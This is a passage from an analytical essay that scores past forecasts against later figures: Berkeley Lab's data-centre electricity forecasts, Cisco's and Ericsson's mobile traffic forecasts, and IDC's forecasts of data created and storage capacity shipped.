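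The ratio also understates the error in growth. Berkeley Lab (2025) gives a revised figure of 58 terawatt-hours for 2014, so the projection started about 21% too high. It then assumed that use would grow by 4% over six years, but use grew by roughly 80%. With the correct starting level, the same growth assumption would have given about 60 terawatt-hours for 2020, a ratio of 0.57.

Part of the error in the starting level resembled Mills's. For some of the most expensive servers, the 2016 report had extended an old trend in power per machine over many years, which gave wattages far higher than those of any such server manufacturers later shipped. Although there were few of these machines, correcting their wattages noticeably changed the total. The rest of the correction to the starting level came from new data on shipments, cooling and server locations.

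The error in growth had a different cause. The 2016 report did not anticipate the rise of AI. Apart from the one that froze efficiency at 2010 levels, its scenarios for 2020 all covered how much further efficiency might improve. The lowest was about 40 terawatt-hours, 33 below the main projection. None allowed for large numbers of a new type of server, so the whole range was too low.

### Forecasts to 2030

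Shehabi and colleagues' 2024 report forecast that data centres would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% of American electricity. The laboratory's newest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that they used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, at the low end of the earlier forecast for that year. It also slightly lowers the estimates for previous years, including the 176 terawatt-hours for 2023. Its main forecast is 464 terawatt-hours for 2028 and 649 for 2030. Reaching 649 would require growth of about 22% a year from 2024, faster than the 18% a year of the previous five years.

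Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. Smith and colleagues give a full range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, expects between about 390 and 800. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast about 430, using broadly the same method as the laboratory. Smith and colleagues attribute much of the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy.

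The number of chips can mislead in the same way as the number of web sites did. Between successive editions, the market research firm that supplies the laboratory's data cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its forecast of revenue from them, because it now expected companies to buy fewer, more powerful chips. Multiplying the new chip count by the old power per chip would have cut the expected electricity use by as much as half without good reason. The firm has dealt with this by expressing future chips as equivalents of one Nvidia model.

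The actual power draw of AI servers is still one of the largest uncertainties. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 a server answering users' requests will run at an average of 20% of its maximum computing rate, and that an idle one draws 20% of its rated power. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 terawatt-hours to the forecast for 2030, more than any other single change they tested. By comparison, cutting future chip shipments by 15% removes 71 terawatt-hours.

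Companies order chips and start buildings well before using them, which helps with forecasts a few years ahead. The slides for *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025) suggest that this works for about three or four years and that longer forecasts are much more speculative. The newest report says that chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Most of the forecast for 2030 therefore depends on machines that nobody had ordered when the laboratory made the forecast.

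### Is AI a repeat of 1999?

Lovins, who had argued with Mills by email, thinks AI forecasters are repeating the old mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) recalls that many people believed the 1999 claims and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. He writes that computers were supposed to use half of America's electricity by 2020, although the *Forbes* article had put it within a decade.

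Lovins points out that national electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024, while data centres' share went from 4.4% to 4.5%. Lovins also estimates that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. Forecasters also can't know how many people will pay for AI services, so companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on power stations and grids they turn out not to need.

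One important weakness in the comparison with Mills is that today's forecasts don't start from an eightfold error, though they may be badly wrong about growth. Mills was wrong about equipment that was already running, and measurements could show it. Today's starting figure comes from the laboratory that corrected Mills, using the same approach of counting equipment and estimating its actual power. The laboratory estimates that data-centre energy use more than tripled between 2014 and 2024.

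National electricity use can also grow slowly while data centres' use grows fast. If data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and slightly under 176 the year before, they added a little over 16, or about 0.4% of national consumption. An increase that small is easy to miss among the effects of weather and the economy. If Smith and colleagues are right about the end of the decade, data centres will then add over 90 terawatt-hours a year, more than 2% of today's national consumption, which would be much harder to miss.

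Lovins's argument about efficiency is stronger. If efficiency quadruples in a year, AI work must grow fivefold for electricity use to rise by 25%. With the same growth in work, electricity use rises by 67% if efficiency only triples, and doesn't rise at all if efficiency also improves fivefold. A forecaster has to estimate the difference between two very fast rates of change, and a modest error in either can change the forecast from rapid growth to no growth. Forecasts based on energy per AI token have the same difficulty.

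In a report funded by the chip maker Nvidia, Koomey, Schmidt and Das took a position between the two. They found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity use up to 2023, although use had grown quickly in some states, and they noted that utilities' projections had usually been too high. But they accepted that data centres' electricity use was growing again and called its future deeply uncertain.

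### When efficiency raises total use

Many people argue that more efficient AI will lead to more use, which economists call the rebound effect. When use grows so much that total energy consumption rises, they often call it the Jevons effect, after the nineteenth-century economist who made this argument about coal.

When energy per unit of use halves, total energy rises only if use more than doubles, which depends largely on how much the price falls. Suppose electricity is 20% of the cost of computing, and a new cooling system halves the electricity needed for each task. The cost of each task falls by only 10%, and few customers would double their use for a 10% discount. If instead a new chip does twice as much work for the same purchase price and the same electricity, the cost of each task halves, so use is much more likely to double.

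Koomey and colleagues make a similar argument without giving figures. Energy is only one cost of computing, they write, so better energy efficiency does not necessarily increase consumption. People usually adopt a new technology because it makes the whole service cheaper or more useful. The new technology may also replace an older one that used more energy, which offsets part of the increase in energy use.

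In the 1990s, the power used per mainframe fell so much that mainframes' total electricity use declined, even though companies were spending more on them. Data centres' total electricity use hardly changed between 2010 and 2016, although people used them far more. AI developers, however, used their efficiency gains to train larger models, and electricity use rose. Koomey and colleagues expect such decisions to depend more on costs and benefits in future, because businesses will pay for a larger model only if it is worth the extra money.

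None of these cases measures the size of the rebound, which would require knowing how much computing people would have bought if efficiency had not improved. The estimate that efficiency saved 620 terawatt-hours holds efficiency at 2010 levels but doesn't reduce demand to reflect the higher cost, so it probably overstates the saving. Without those efficiency gains, some of the online services that grew quickly in those years might have remained too expensive to offer.

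Forecasters who expect energy per unit of AI use to fall by 90%, but leave use per user unchanged, will probably underestimate electricity use. Assuming that use always grows enough to cancel the saving would also have been wrong for mainframes, and for data centres during most of the 2010s.

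## Mobile data: forecasts revised every year

Cisco's Visual Networking Index is the clearest record of a per-user forecast. For more than a decade, Cisco forecast the world's mobile data traffic every year, usually five years ahead, in enough detail for others to check the parts as well as the total. Its forecasts were about 50% too high for 2014 to 2016 and too low for 2018 to 2020. Much of the early error came from Cisco's estimate of existing traffic.

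### From devices to exabytes

Cisco explained its method in the February 2013 edition. It started with the number of phones, tablets, laptops and other devices, and estimated how many of their owners would use each application, such as video. It multiplied those users by the minutes they would spend on the application and by the kilobytes per minute, which it linked to connection speeds in each country. It also estimated offload, the traffic that devices would send over a fixed line instead of the mobile network, mostly by Wi-Fi.

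The 2015 edition's video forecast can be roughly reconstructed. According to Hill, in *Cisco Mobile VNI 2015*, Cisco expected 5.2 billion mobile users in 2019, watching an average of 30 hours of video a month, up from about three hours in 2014. It expected mobile networks to carry 292 exabytes (292 billion gigabytes) a year, or 24.3 exabytes a month, and 72% of that to be video. Dividing the 17.5 exabytes of monthly video by 5.2 billion users and 1,800 minutes per user gives 1.9 megabytes a minute, or a quarter of a megabit a second. That is low for video, so the 30 hours may include some viewing over Wi-Fi.

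The errors in the components of Cisco's 2013 forecast for 2016 largely cancelled out. The table compares the forecast with what Cisco reported in 2017, using figures from Hill's *Key takeways from Cisco's VNI Mobile 2016*. The forecast number of smartphones assumes steady growth between Cisco's figures for 2012 and 2017.

| 2016 | Forecast in 2013 | Reported in 2017 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
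| Smartphones (billions) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| Gigabytes a month per smartphone | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.27 |
| Smartphone traffic (exabytes a month) | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.83 |
| Traffic from other devices (exabytes a month) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Total (exabytes a month) | 7.4 | 7.2 | 1.03 |

Cisco underestimated the number of smartphones, overestimated the use of each one, and greatly overestimated traffic from all other devices. Laptops with their own mobile connection produced 46% of mobile traffic in 2012, and Cisco, like Ericsson, expected the market for these laptops to keep growing.

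### One year and five years ahead

Cisco published each forecast around February, starting from its estimate of traffic at the end of the previous year. Cisco (2019) later posted a restated series on its user forum, so each forecast can be compared with two outcomes. For 2010 to 2012, the forecasts below apply Cisco's predicted growth to its starting figure at the time. The predicted growth was 149% for 2010 (IEEE Techblog, 2011, *Cisco Visual Networking Index Update*), 131% for 2011 (Cisco, 2012) and 110% for 2012 (Farrar, 2013, *In the kingdom of the blind…*). Farrar, a telecommunications consultant, compared the editions for years. The figures are in petabytes a month.

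| Year | Forecast | First reported | Forecast ratio | Restated in 2019 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 224 | 237 | 0.95 | 199 | 1.13 |
| 2011 | 547 | 597 | 0.92 | 399 | 1.37 |
| 2012 | 1,254 | 885 | 1.42 | 686 | 1.83 |
| 2013 | 1,577 | 1,488 | 1.06 | 1,292 | 1.22 |
| 2014 | 2,600 | 2,500 | 1.04 | 2,379 | 1.09 |

Four of the five forecasts were within 10% of Cisco's first estimates, but all five were too high compared with the restated figures. In 2012 Cisco reported that traffic had grown by 133% in 2011, slightly more than it had forecast, but in the restated series traffic only doubled that year. A forecast and the first estimate of the outcome can agree because the same firm made both with much the same assumptions.

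The five-year forecasts are in exabytes a month. The last two columns score the starting level and the growth separately.

| Published | For | Forecast | Later figure | Forecast ratio | Starting level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2014 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.51 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 2011 | 2015 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 2012 | 2016 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| 2013 | 2017 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
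| 2014 | 2018 | 15.8 | 19.0 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| 2015 | 2019 | 24.3 | 28.6 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 2016 | 2020 | 30 | 40.8 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first two forecasts come from Cisco (2010) and Cisco (2011), and the forecast for 2018 comes from Farrar's *Still going down?* (2014). The forecast for 2020 is approximate because Advanced Television's *Cisco predicts 8-fold increase in mobile data traffic* (2016) gives only the eightfold growth.

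Cisco's forecast for 2016 was 60% too high, almost entirely because it started from too high a figure for 2011 traffic. Cisco put that figure at 597 petabytes in 2012, then lowered it to 520 in 2013 and 399 in 2019. Its growth forecast was close to the 17-fold increase in the restated series, at 18-fold from 2011 to 2016. The forecast for 2017 was almost exactly right, but only because a starting figure that was 29% too high offset a growth forecast that was a quarter too low.

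The later figure for 2017 is an estimate, and those for 2018 to 2020 are Cisco's later projections. These figures were probably not too high. Ericsson and Cisco both put traffic in 2016 at 6.7 exabytes, but for 2021 Ericsson estimated 65 exabytes, while Cisco had projected 57. Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026* puts traffic in the second quarter of 2019 at just over 30 exabytes, compared with Cisco's 28.6 for the end of that year. The two figures are not quite comparable because Ericsson's includes fixed wireless access, in which a home gets its broadband over the mobile network.

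Ericsson's forecasts, unlike Cisco's, were too low. In November 2011 it expected 4.6 exabytes a month in 2016, which was 0.69 times the actual traffic, and in 2015 it expected 51 exabytes a month in 2021, which was 0.78 times the actual traffic. In February 2012, Cisco forecast more than twice as much traffic for 2016 as Ericsson had. Both companies sell network equipment, so wanting to encourage sales can't by itself explain why Cisco's forecast was too high and Ericsson's too low.

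Cisco lowered its growth forecasts as the market matured. Brookings' *Forecasting Mobile Data Traffic Growth* (2014) shows that the predicted rate fell from 131% a year in the 2009 edition to 61% in the 2014 edition. Extended to 2018, the first rate gives 143 exabytes a month and the second gives 16. Cisco later put 2018 traffic at 19 exabytes a month, so it was right to lower the rate but lowered it slightly too much.

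An aggregate trend forecast did surprisingly well over a longer period. According to RCR Wireless News, the consultant Keith Mallinson predicted in 2011 that mobile traffic would grow 1,000-fold in the 15 years from 2010, or 58% a year. He reasoned that falling costs would let operators keep cutting the price of data. In *Fifteen years on, how did that 1,000x mobile broadband forecast fare?*, Mallinson (2026) called the forecast "sort-of right". Traffic grew about 730-fold, from Cisco's restated 199 petabytes in 2010 to Ericsson's 146 exabytes at the end of 2025, or about 1,020-fold including fixed wireless access. But annual growth varied widely. Traffic doubled in 2011 and grew by only about a fifth in 2025, so 58% would have been a poor forecast for most single years.

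### Correcting the starting figure

Cisco's largest restatement was for the United States. In February 2016, it cut its estimate of American mobile traffic at the end of 2014 from 531 petabytes a month to 322, to match a survey of mobile operators by their trade association, CTIA. The survey showed growth of only 26% in 2014.

Farrar had pointed out the problem three years earlier. Cisco put American traffic at 127 petabytes in December 2011. CTIA surveyed operators with 97% of the country's connections and found that their traffic averaged 105.5 petabytes a month in the first half of 2012. Both figures could be right only if traffic had fallen, but it was growing rapidly at the time.

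The corrected figure may have been slightly too low. Cisco acknowledged that some operators had reported growth of more than 50% in 2014. Farrar (2016) noted in *Cisco shoots CTIA's hostage to fortune…* that CTIA's total for 2014 averaged about 340 petabytes a month. Because traffic was rising, December should have been above that average, not below it.

Cisco hardly changed its growth forecast. Cisco (2016) told a customer that it still expected growth of 56% in 2015 and 42% a year from then to 2020. Applying those rates to both starting figures shows what the correction did:

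*531 × 1.56 × 1.42⁵ = 4,780 petabytes a month in 2020*

*322 × 1.56 × 1.42⁵ = 2,900 petabytes a month in 2020*

The old starting figure makes the forecast 65% higher in every year. But the gap in petabytes, which determines how much equipment an operator needs, grows from 209 in 2014 to about 1,900 in 2020.

Restatements can also make recent growth look faster. In 2013 Cisco reported that world traffic had grown by 70% in 2012, from 520 to 885 petabytes. A year earlier it had put the 2011 figure at 597 petabytes, which would have made the growth 48%. Applying the 70% growth rate to the earlier figure of 597 would have given a total that Cisco never published.

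Some revision is unavoidable. When a user asked why the estimate of world traffic for 2016 had dropped from 7.2 exabytes a month to 6.7, Cisco replied that the latest year in each edition was an estimate, which it corrected once operators and regulators had reported. Cisco also corrected some estimates upward, such as traffic for 2015, which it first put at 3.7 exabytes a month and raised to 4.4 the next year.

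Cisco made its record harder to check by removing old editions from its website. In 2013, in reply to a complaint on the industry blog Disruptive Wireless, a company representative said Cisco had always posted only the latest forecast, but the blog's author found an older one still there. In 2016 Cisco wrote that its initial projections in each of the last five years had been within 10% of the data it now reported for 2015. But its world forecasts for 2015 were 6.3 exabytes in the 2011 edition, 6.9 in 2012 and 4.7 in 2013, while the figure it first reported was 3.7. Perhaps it meant its one-year forecasts, which were usually close to its own first estimates.

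### The case for more radio spectrum

Mobile networks send data over radio frequencies, or spectrum, which governments allocate. In October 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, forecast that mobile traffic would grow 35-fold between 2009 and 2014. The forecast drew partly on Cisco (2010), which predicted 48-fold growth in North America. The FCC's chairman and others cited such numbers as evidence of a coming "spectrum crisis".

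In 2015 CTIA, which wanted more spectrum for its members, promoted a paper in which the consultancy Brattle Group called the FCC's forecast "remarkably accurate". Brattle relied on Cisco's latest estimates instead of CTIA's own survey. Eight months later, Cisco cut its estimate of North American traffic in 2014 from 562 petabytes a month to 360. Using the new estimate, Farrar calculated that traffic had grown 22-fold since 2009, which gives the FCC a forecast ratio of 1.6 and Cisco one of 2.2. With the old estimate, growth would have been 34-fold and the FCC's forecast would have looked almost exactly right. The 22-fold figure also depends on Cisco's estimate for 2009, and Farrar could not rule out that Cisco had changed that too.

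Even an accurate traffic forecast does not determine how much spectrum operators need, because they can reduce the spectrum needed for each gigabyte. They can build more masts, so that fewer people share each one, or install equipment that carries more data on the same frequencies.

A reader commenting on Cisco's 2016 announcement argued that a spectrum shortage would have held back connection speeds, which were instead rising quickly. The reader thought operators could increase capacity 10 to 25 times without investing much more. Robert Pepper of Cisco replied that better technology alone could not keep up with video, and that traffic in the busiest hour would grow 45% a year while average traffic grew 42%. Over five years, that difference raises the ratio of peak to average traffic by only 11%, so the case for more spectrum depended mostly on how fast total traffic grew and how quickly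 equipment improved.

### Wi-Fi, data caps and cheap data

The largest source of error in the forecasts of the early 2010s was Wi-Fi, which moved more mobile data onto fixed lines than expected. In 2012, Cisco forecast that mobile devices would produce 13.9 exabytes a month in 2016 and send 22% of it over fixed lines. A year later, its forecast for the total was almost the same, at 13.8 exabytes, but the share sent over fixed lines had risen to nearly half. This cut the forecast for traffic on mobile networks from 10.8 exabytes a month to 7.4.

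People moved even more data to Wi-Fi than the revised forecast assumed. In 2017 Cisco reported that mobile devices had sent 10.7 exabytes a month over fixed lines in 2016, or 60% of their total, and 7.2 exabytes a month over mobile networks. The 2012 forecast was therefore 22% too low for all data from these devices, but 50% too high for the data that mobile operators carried.

The estimate of the Wi-Fi share was weak. Farrar (2013), in *Cisco*, found that Cisco had put the share for American smartphones and tablets at 21% in 2010 in one edition and 49% in 2011 in the next. Cisco expected the share to rise in the first edition but to fall in the second. Disruptive Wireless also questioned whether all this traffic was diverted from mobile networks. People use more data when Wi-Fi is fast and free, so some of the 10.7 exabytes would not have existed without it.

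Cisco also blamed data caps for the slow growth of 2012. Operators had moved most customers from unlimited plans to plans with a monthly allowance, and Vodafone's traffic growth fell from 69% to 34% in a year. But Cisco's own study of mobile data users found that average use rose 88% between October 2011 and September 2012, with no statistically significant slowdown. At the end of the study, Android users on capped plans used 1.1 gigabytes a month, and those on unlimited plans used 1.6. Heavy users probably preferred unlimited plans, so the caps may explain only part of that gap.

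Video traffic can rise or fall even if people watch for the same number of minutes. Sharper pictures increase the data used per minute, while better compression and operators' limits on video speed reduce it. Ericsson lists operators' traffic management among the influences on growth but does not estimate its effect.

Then several operators made data much cheaper. In 2015 a large American operator stopped counting some popular video services against customers' allowances, and its competitors soon did the same. Jio launched its cheap 4G service in India in 2016, attracting many heavy users, and Ericsson dates its effect on world traffic to 2017. In 2018 price competition in China helped push growth in world traffic to around 90%. Forecasters could not have predicted these sudden price changes from past minutes and kilobytes of use.

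Cisco was discussing the possible return of unlimited plans when it published its 2015 forecast, but the forecast still turned out too low. The heaviest 1% of users generated 52% of traffic in 2010 but only 18% in 2014, so operators had less reason to fear that unlimited plans would let a few people fill their networks.

Some of Cisco's critics were wrong about growth too. Farrar expected use per person to rise by perhaps 30% a year or less, in addition to growth from the spread of smartphones. Use per smartphone rose by 43% a year from 2016 to 2021, by Ericsson's figures. Disruptive Wireless expected people who bought smartphones late to use them much less, but this soon proved wrong in India, a very large market.

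Farrar's explanation for the pattern of errors has held up better. He wrote that analysts often forecast too little when growth is speeding up and too much when it is slowing. In Cisco's restated series, growth fell from 165% in 2010 to 72% in 2012, and Cisco's forecasts from those years were too high. Growth then rose to 88% in 2013, and the forecasts that followed were too low.

### Is use per smartphone levelling off?

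Growth in mobile data per smartphone has slowed a great deal since 2018. The table uses Ericsson's averages, including those in Ericsson's *Mobile data traffic outlook* and IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). Growth and gigabytes added are yearly averages since the previous row.

| End of year | Gigabytes a month | Growth (% a year) | Gigabytes added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
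| 2016 | 1.9 | – | – |
| 2021 | 11.4 | 43 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 22 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 2026 (projected) | 25 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 2032 (forecast) | 46 | 11 | 3.5 |

As with electricity after 1970, the slowdown is obvious in percentages but not in absolute amounts. Data use per smartphone is still growing by more gigabytes a year than it did before, so it has not saturated. But a network whose traffic grows 14% a year needs much less new equipment, relative to what it already has, than one whose traffic grows 43%.

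Total traffic is growing faster than mobile traffic alone because it includes fixed wireless access. It reached 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% in a year. Without fixed wireless, Ericsson's forecast implies about 170 exabytes a month at the end of 2026, about 16% more than a year earlier. The two kinds of traffic are partly linked, since a household that gets broadband through fixed wireless may watch less video over its phones' own connections.

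People disagree about whether Ericsson has been too optimistic. In November 2019 it forecast that in 2025 the average smartphone would use 24 gigabytes a month and mobile traffic would reach 160 exabytes. The outcomes were 22 gigabytes and 146 exabytes. Those forecast ratios, 1.09 and 1.10 over six years, are very good for this industry. Ericsson lowered its forecast several times between 2019 and 2025 because augmented-reality glasses and similar devices did not sell as expected. Iain Morris of the trade publication Light Reading argued in December 2026 that the company had been wrong about 5G traffic.

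Morris's concern about slower growth is better supported. Operators bought $45 billion of radio network equipment in 2022 and $35 billion in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia. Equipment makers report that AI software lets existing radios carry more data, which would further reduce the need for new ones. New AI services have barely affected traffic so far. On one network Ericsson measured, generative AI apps produced 0.31% of mobile data in autumn 2026, although that was five times their share 18 months earlier.

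In 2025, the average smartphone used 37 gigabytes a month in the India region, 25 in Western Europe and 5 in sub-Saharan Africa. The world average could therefore keep rising for years as poorer regions catch up, even if Europeans used no more than they do now. The argument for saturation is that video makes up about three-quarters of mobile traffic, and people have only so many hours to watch it. Ericsson nevertheless expects Western Europe to reach 59 gigabytes by 2031, growing 15% a year, among the fastest rates of any region. Many Europeans already have Wi-Fi at home, so to meet that forecast they would have to use far more mobile data elsewhere, or stop using Wi-Fi for some of what they do at home.

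## Cloud storage: data created and data kept

A mobile network has to carry all the traffic its users produce, but a storage provider only has to hold the data they keep. The best-known storage forecasts, from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), mainly cover how much data the world creates. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*, from March 2021, estimated that the world created 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or a trillion gigabytes). The world's storage devices could hold 6.7 zettabytes, and less than 2% of the new data was still stored in 2021.

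### How IDC counts

IDC's estimate is a per-user forecast that counts devices instead of people. According to *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), IDC estimates how many devices of each of more than 70 kinds are in use, including phones, surveillance cameras and petrol pumps, and how much data each kind creates, copies and consumes, then adds up the results.

IDC expected 55.9 billion connected devices to create 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, or 1.4 terabytes each. It said that counting radio tags would bring the total to more than 150 billion devices, which would cut the average to about half a terabyte. Neither average describes a typical device, because video cameras produce most of the data. IDC probably also overestimated the number of devices, since IoT Analytics' estimate was much lower.

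Even a perfect count of this kind would not measure demand for storage. A security camera that records a terabyte a month and then records over it creates 12 terabytes a year but needs only a one-terabyte disk. If a million people stream a five-gigabyte film, they add five million gigabytes to the total, but a streaming company that keeps the film in 100 places needs only 500 gigabytes of disk. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* notes that a popular cat picture could count a million times. Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, estimates that only a tenth of the data is original.

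The 64.2 zettabytes are also one year's output, while the 6.7 zettabytes are the total capacity of all the devices in use, many of which already hold older data. Most of the year's data was never meant to be stored. *The Digital Universe in 2020* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2012) gives unrecorded phone calls and television pictures as examples. The difference of more than 57 zettabytes between the two figures therefore does not measure a shortage of storage.

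### Forecasts of data created

The table compares IDC's forecasts with its later estimates, in zettabytes. The first two forecasts come from Gantz and Reinsel, the third from Enterprise Storage Forum's *Worldwide Data Will Surge to 163 Zettabytes by 2025*, and the fourth from Reinsel and colleagues. The last forecast applies the 23% annual growth that IDC predicted in 2021.

| Published | For | Forecast | Later estimate | Forecast ratio |
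|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2010 | 0.988 | 1.227 | 0.81 |
| 2012 | 2020 | 40 | 64.2 | 0.62 |
| 2017 | 2025 | 163 | 218 | 0.75 |
| 2018 | 2025 | 175 | 218 | 0.80 |
| 2021 | 2025 | 181 | 218 | 0.83 |

Larini, IDC's chief executive, gave the figure of 218 zettabytes for 2025, or 6.9 million gigabytes a second. IDC's newest forecast, of 274.4 zettabytes in 2026 and 718.5 in 2030, supports that figure. At the growth rate IDC gives, 26.9% a year, reaching 718.5 zettabytes in 2030 would require starting from 218 in 2025.

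All five forecasts were too low, although companies that sell storage sponsored several of them. IDC's 2010 and 2014 editions were also too low, forecasting 35 and 44 zettabytes for 2020. Part of the error for 2020 came from the pandemic, when people working and entertaining themselves at home created unusually large amounts of data.

These scores are weaker evidence than the ones for mobile data, where operators could count the traffic on their networks. Nobody can count all the data the world creates, so both the forecasts and the outcomes come from IDC's model.

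IDC's model and definitions have also changed. In 2012 the total covered data created, copied and consumed. In 2018 IDC defined the total as data captured, created and copied, although its method still included a calculation for consumption. The definition in IDC (2025) mentions consumption again. IDC also added device types and revised its assumptions in 2021, so some of the gap between 40 and 64.2 zettabytes may come from changes in how IDC counted data.

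### Forecasts of capacity shipped

A forecast of how much storage capacity manufacturers will ship is more useful for deciding whether to build a disk factory. Reinsel and colleagues wrote that the industry would have to ship over 22 zettabytes from 2018 to 2025. Datanami reported 42 zettabytes, but this is probably a mistake, since Seagate, the disk maker that sponsored the study, also gave 22. Datanami's article also misstates the growth in data as 61% a year, when the forecast implies 27%.

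IBM researchers have collected figures for what manufacturers shipped. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024) covers the years to 2023. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) adds 2024, and Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) add 2025. The table totals the shipments for all eight years, in zettabytes. Flash is the storage on memory chips used in phones and solid-state drives.

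| Medium | Forecast, 2018–25 | Shipped, 2018–25 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 13.0 | 9.5 | 1.36 |
| Flash | 5.7 | 4.9 | 1.17 |
| Tape, optical discs and other | 3.3 | 0.4 (tape only) | – |
| Total | 22 | 14.9 | 1.48 |

The total is slightly unfair to IDC because the shipments leave out optical discs. For disk and flash together, the ratio is 1.30. Tape makers advertise capacity for compressed data, which is 2.5 times the physical capacity. TechRadar's *Tape storage is not dead yet* converts the 176.5 exabytes that tape makers reported for 2024 to 70.6 exabytes of physical capacity. Using the advertised capacity for all eight years would add only 0.7 zettabytes to the total.

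Nearly all the error in IDC's forecast came in the second half of the period. IDC expected manufacturers to ship more than 6.9 zettabytes from 2018 to 2021, and they shipped 6.4. The rest of its forecast, about 15 zettabytes, was for 2022 to 2025, when manufacturers shipped 8.5.

So IDC's 2018 study forecast too little data and too much storage. Correcting the data forecast without changing the share of data assumed to be stored would have made the storage forecast worse. IDC's 2021 forecast had the same two errors. IDC expected installed capacity to grow by 19.2% a year, from 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 to 16.1 in 2025. If devices last five years, shipments from 2021 to 2025 give an installed capacity of 10.5 zettabytes, so the forecast was 1.5 times this estimate. The same calculation gives 6.2 zettabytes for 2020, close to IDC's 6.7, so five years seems a reasonable assumption.

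Sources disagree on how much storage was shipped. For disks in 2021, StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Perfectly Flat Y/Y in 2021 at 259 Million Units* (2022) gives 1,338 exabytes, while Lauhoff and Decad give 1,418. The gap is much larger for 2025. ITCandor's *Raw storage sales grow 22% to $241b* counts only 1.4 zettabytes of all types in the year to September 2025, while Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures for disk and flash in 2025 add up to about 2.6 zettabytes. If the lower counts are right, IDC's forecasts were even further above the outcome.

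IDC did better on the kind of storage that data centres would buy. In 2018 it expected disks, rather than flash, to provide over 80% of the capacity shipped to businesses by the end of 2025. Figures in *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before* (Monroe, 2025) put the disk share at 78% in 2024. Flash is too expensive to replace disk for most data. Western Digital, a disk maker, estimates that solid-state (flash) drives cost six times as much per bit (DSHR's Blog, 2025).

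### Why people keep so little

IDC estimates that the data created each year more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, while installed storage capacity only doubled, to about 13 zettabytes. A forecaster who assumed in 2020 that capacity would grow in proportion to data created would have predicted 29 zettabytes for 2026, more than twice IDC's estimate.

Price is one reason. At the average 2020 disk price of $18.80 a terabyte, the disks alone would have cost $1.2 trillion to store all the data the world created that year. Buyers spent $22.4 billion on disks. IDC wrote in 2021 that many companies thought their old data might be valuable but could not justify the cost of keeping it longer.

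Disk prices are also falling more slowly than they used to. According to Lauhoff and his co-authors, the price per terabyte fell by 19% a year from 2012 to 2020, but by only 4% a year from 2020 to 2025. A company with a fixed budget could buy 23% more capacity each year in the first period and less than 5% more in the second. Anyone who extended the earlier growth in capacity was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that prices would keep falling as quickly or budgets would rise.

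Organisations that rent storage from a cloud provider still bear the cost of keeping data. According to DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), David Boland of the provider Wasabi told the meeting that about half the organisations Wasabi had surveyed were over budget for cloud storage. They paid about twice the advertised price because of additional fees. Wasabi competes with the large cloud providers, so it has an interest in this finding.

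Deletion limits storage more directly. If a company creates 10 terabytes of records a year and deletes them after seven years, it eventually holds 70 terabytes. Deleting them after three years instead reduces that to 30, even though the company creates just as much data. A forecast based on yearly data creation wouldn't reflect the change.

Providers can also store the same files in less space. With deduplication, the software recognises identical files or blocks of data and keeps one copy, with pointers to it from everywhere else. Compression rewrites the data in a shorter form. Providers then have to add space back, because disks fail and they need a way to recover what was on them. Suppose customers store 100 petabytes (100,000 terabytes), of which deduplication removes a fifth and compression removes a quarter of the rest:

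*100 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 petabytes*

Keeping three copies of everything would take 180 petabytes. The provider could instead split each file into pieces and add a few extra pieces for rebuilding any that are lost. If the extra pieces add 40% to the original 60 petabytes, it needs 84 petabytes. If its disks are 80% full, it must install 225 petabytes with the first method or 105 with the second. Changing the method can cut the number of disks by more than half, even if the number of customers and the amount each stores stay the same.

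The savings from these techniques vary greatly. Monroe assumes that businesses compress very little of what they keep on disk, and that only about 5% of the flash capacity they buy uses strong compression. Photos and films are usually compressed already, so compressing them again saves little space.

IBM's *Preservation or Deletion* predicted that limited budgets and fuller use of existing equipment would hold growth in business storage to about 25% a year from 2022 to 2030. Even that looks high so far, as Monroe estimates that capacity shipped to businesses grew 16.4% a year from 2020 to 2025. However, he expects growth of about 25% a year until 2030 because of generative AI.

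### The end of unlimited storage

When providers offered unlimited storage, a few customers used an enormous amount. Microsoft began offering it to home subscribers of its Office software in 2014 and announced in November 2015 that it would end the offer. It explained that a small number of people had backed up several computers each and stored whole film collections, and that some held more than 75 terabytes, 14,000 times the average.

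The average user therefore stored about 5.4 gigabytes. If one account in 140,000 held 75 terabytes, those accounts would hold a tenth of all the data. A sample of several thousand users would probably include none of these accounts and so underestimate the average, while a trial that happened to attract even one would greatly overestimate it.

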